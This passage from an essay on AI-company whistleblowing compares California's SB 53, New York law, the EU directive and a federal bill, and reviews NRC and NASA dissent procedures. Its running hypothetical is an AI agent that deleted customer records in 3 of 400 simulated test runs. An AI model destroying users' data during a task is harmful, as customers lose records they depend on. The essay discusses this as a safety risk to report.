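| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | None | Internal channels, authorities, and sometimes the public | Set by each country; the employer must justify the punishment |
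| Federal bill (not in force) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Substantial and specific danger that the company failed to address appropriately | Managers, regulators, attorney general, Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

The federal bill has gaps that would affect AI staff in particular. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill leaves out researchers at independent organisations that test a company's models, and does nothing about an employee's visa. The bill also does not mention shares, and courts disagree about whether back pay includes shares an employee has not yet earned. An engineer earning $300,000 a year who spent a year out of work would receive $600,000 in double back pay, less than a third of what Kokotajlo stood to lose in shares.

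### The release case under each law

SB 53 would probably not protect the tester. If the company built its agent on another firm's model, it may not be a frontier developer. Even if it is one, the harm is too small. At the upper estimate, 22 customers a week would permanently lose their records. If each lost $1 million, the total would be $22 million a week, spread over separate incidents. The manager seems to have broken no law by making an honest decision to release the agent, so California's general whistleblower law doesn't protect the tester either.

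That changes if the company advertises the 400 tests and hides the deletions. Misleading customers may be illegal under consumer protection or advertising law, and any employee who reasonably believed it was illegal could report it to a government agency. Here the law is consistent with Davis's complicity theory, though the only legal question is whether the deception is illegal.

In New York, lost business records would rarely count as a danger to public health or safety. But if one of the customers were a clinic and the agent might delete patients' allergy records, the tester would have a much stronger claim.

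The tester would be safest in the EU, because of data protection law rather than the AI Act. Customers' files almost certainly contain personal information, which EU law requires companies to protect against accidental loss or destruction, and the directive covers reports of likely breaches. An engineer in Dublin could therefore be protected for sending a regulator the same report that might get an engineer in San Francisco fired.

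Under the federal bill, the tester would have to show a danger to public safety, as in New York, and also that the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to it. The company could argue that the manager responded appropriately by reading the report and replying that the tests were unrealistic. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove this wording because it gives employers a ready defence and leaves courts to settle its meaning over many years. New York's rule is a better way to give the company a fair chance to fix the problem first, which a supporter could offer as a reason for the federal wording. It requires the engineer to notify the employer, which a saved email can prove, but not to prove that the employer's response was inadequate.

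These differences make legal protection a poor guide to what an engineer morally ought to report, because the customers lose the same records wherever the tester works.

### What AI companies promise their staff

OpenAI published its "Raising Concerns" policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and expanded it in January 2026. The policy describes how employees can report a problem, forbids retaliation, and confirms their right to go to government agencies. OpenAI has also run an anonymous hotline since April 2024.

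Transformer criticised the policy as too general and noted that reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. AIWI had similar worries and questioned whether the promise not to retaliate is legally binding. The objection about the legal team is more serious for an overruled engineer, because a lawyer can judge whether the company might be liable for deleted files but isn't the right person to judge whether 400 simulated jobs resemble real ones.

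AIWI reports that by January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it. Google's parent company did not answer Transformer's questions about whether it would publish an AI whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies' whistleblowing policies, including whether they state clearly that confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports. On that measure, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored 0.

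These grades measure what companies have written down, and a company with a low score could still treat dissenters well. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, wants companies to publish the number and outcomes of the reports they receive. That would be more informative, though a low count could mean that little goes wrong or that nobody trusts the reporting channel. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer asked.

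In California, SB 53 now requires some of these procedures. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send the person who made the report a monthly update, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. LawAI points out that an engineer who reports in good faith may use the channel, but is protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe what they report. An engineer whose warning was sincere but poorly supported could therefore lack protection if somebody worked out who sent it.

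### Procedures for overruled experts

Whistleblowing channels exist mainly to catch misconduct. In the release case, there may have been no misconduct, and the tester needs a second opinion more than an investigation. Two American agencies have procedures for getting one.

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, can file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. A small panel of people who did not make the original decision reviews the evidence, and the employee can suggest names for one of its seats. A senior manager decides after reading the panel's report, and the employee can appeal that decision to the agency's top staff official.

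Michael Peck, an NRC inspector, used this process in 2013. He argued that the Diablo Canyon plant in California should shut down until its owner could show that it would withstand the shaking nearby faults might cause. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in September 2014, more than a year after he had filed. The plant kept running throughout. Unlike Boisjoly, Peck got a detailed answer from people who had studied his argument, but it would have come too late if he had been right and an earthquake had struck that winter.

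NASA designed its dissent procedure after losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. During the flight, engineers wanted pictures of the damaged wing, and managers did not obtain them. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email calling this decision wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it. NASA now tells staff who disagree with a decision that they can accept it, support it despite disagreeing, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the document to the next level of management. The dispute can go as high as the head of NASA. If time is short, they can present it orally and write it up later. NASA also gave its engineering and safety officials a chain of command separate from the managers who run each programme.

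In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who led NASA, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor chose not to appeal, because the crew could shelter at the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely in July. That doesn't prove Griffin right, just as earlier safe flights didn't prove that the O-rings that failed on Challenger were sound. But Griffin had heard the objection directly, unlike the officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger.

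It is harder to say how well either procedure works in general. Scolese and O'Connor were senior officials, and a junior engineer might find it much harder to oppose the head of NASA. In the NRC's own surveys, some employees who had used its process thought it had hurt their careers. A panel that rejected every dissent could be biased or could have received only weak ones, so the share of dissents that succeed is not a good measure. A better test would be to check five years later how many of the rejected dissents had been right.

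NASA's procedure suits the release case better than the NRC's because it can finish within ten days. The tester and manager could spend an afternoon writing a page together, stating that the agent deleted records in 3 of 400 simulated runs, that nobody had set a limit beforehand, and that they disagree about how closely the tests resemble real jobs. An executive could read the page and decide the next day. Writing it together would also force the manager to explain what was unrealistic about the tests.

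### The case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to oppose a broad right to disclose. Transformer reports that executives fear staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. A detailed account of a flaw can also help attackers before the company has fixed it, and the logs in the release case may contain customers' private data. Confidentiality also helps safety, because people write more frankly when they don't expect their words to be published. If any memo might be leaked, engineers might stop putting their concerns in writing, and future investigators would have no records like Boisjoly's warning of July 1985.

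These arguments are strong against a general right to publish but weak against confidential reports to a regulator. SB 53 addresses most of them by exempting employees' reports from California's public records law and requiring officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing reports on. Regulators can still leak information or make mistakes, but companies already trust them with financial records and drug trial data.

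The difficult case is when a regulator has the report and does nothing. For many AI dangers, no American agency has clear authority, and LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The EU's rule is similar, and it seems a fair compromise, since a company can usually keep a dispute private by giving an adequate answer in time.

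### Safe channels and the duty to use them

The best argument against requiring engineers to speak out is that doing so might harm them. That argument is much weaker if a company offers a low-risk channel for warnings, and an engineer who still says nothing is harder to excuse. By the earlier calculation, an engineer should send a memo to an executive even if the warning has only about an 11% chance of being right.

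But a safe channel must also be able to change the decision. In that calculation, the threshold depends on the harm to the engineer from speaking, divided by the chance that speaking stops the release. A report with a harm of 0.5 and a 1% chance has the same threshold, 55%, as one with a harm of 15 and a 30% chance. So a safe hotline that almost never changes anything gives an engineer no more reason to speak than an effective channel that leads to severe retaliation. This strengthens Koch's case for publishing outcomes, because employees can't judge how strong their duty is if only the company knows whether reports make a difference.

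New channels can also delay external disclosure. If an engineer must exhaust them all first, as De George's third condition suggests, a company with a hotline, an ethics office and a board committee could keep the engineer busy until long after the release. Under SB 53, the first monthly update might arrive three weeks after the agent had shipped. It would be more reasonable to require the engineer to use at least one channel that can reach someone with the power to decide before the harm occurs. If no channel can, the engineer should not have to pursue the matter further internally.

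The lack of a safe reporting channel excuses some kinds of silence. It would be harsh to blame an engineer on a work visa for not writing to a newspaper when no law protected them and the company had a record of firing critics. But they could still ask their manager what evidence would justify a delay, or refuse to write a false safety statement. The lack of a channel also makes the company more responsible. Executives who give staff no safe way to report bad news cause their own ignorance, so they can't later use it as an excuse.

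### What managers and companies owe in return

When a company asks engineers to sign a confidentiality agreement, it closes off most of the ways they could warn the people at risk. In exchange, it owes them an effective way to raise concerns internally. This obligation comes from the agreement itself, so it applies even where no law requires a hotline. If the company demands broad secrecy but offers no real appeal, it leaves engineers with a moral responsibility that is almost impossible to fulfill.

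Managers keep the right to decide, as Boisjoly insisted, but they owe the engineer a decision based on the evidence and a reason specific enough to check. "The simulated customers had no folder permissions, and real ones do" would be specific enough, because the tester could check whether it was true. The manager should also tell superiors that an expert objected, which Mulloy failed to do, because someone who has just won an argument is badly placed to judge whether superiors need to know about it.

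A manager can retaliate against an engineer who raised a safety warning without firing them. Leaving the engineer out of planning meetings, for example, punishes them without creating a record that a court would notice. A company could watch for this by having someone outside the team check the engineer's pay, assignments and reviews for the following year. These checks would also protect managers, who sometimes have good reasons to criticise an engineer who has recently raised a warning.

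Engineers have obligations too. They should report the evidence against their view, tell their manager before going to an executive unless that would put them or the evidence at risk, and accept ordinary business decisions after a fair hearing. A company may limit how long an appeal can delay a release, as long as someone with authority hears the appeal before the release goes ahead.

After the release, the manager still has a duty to keep the tester informed. The tester should be among the first to know if the agent starts deleting records. The manager should also tell the tester if it deletes nothing for six months, because testers can't get better at giving warnings if they never learn which ones were false alarms.
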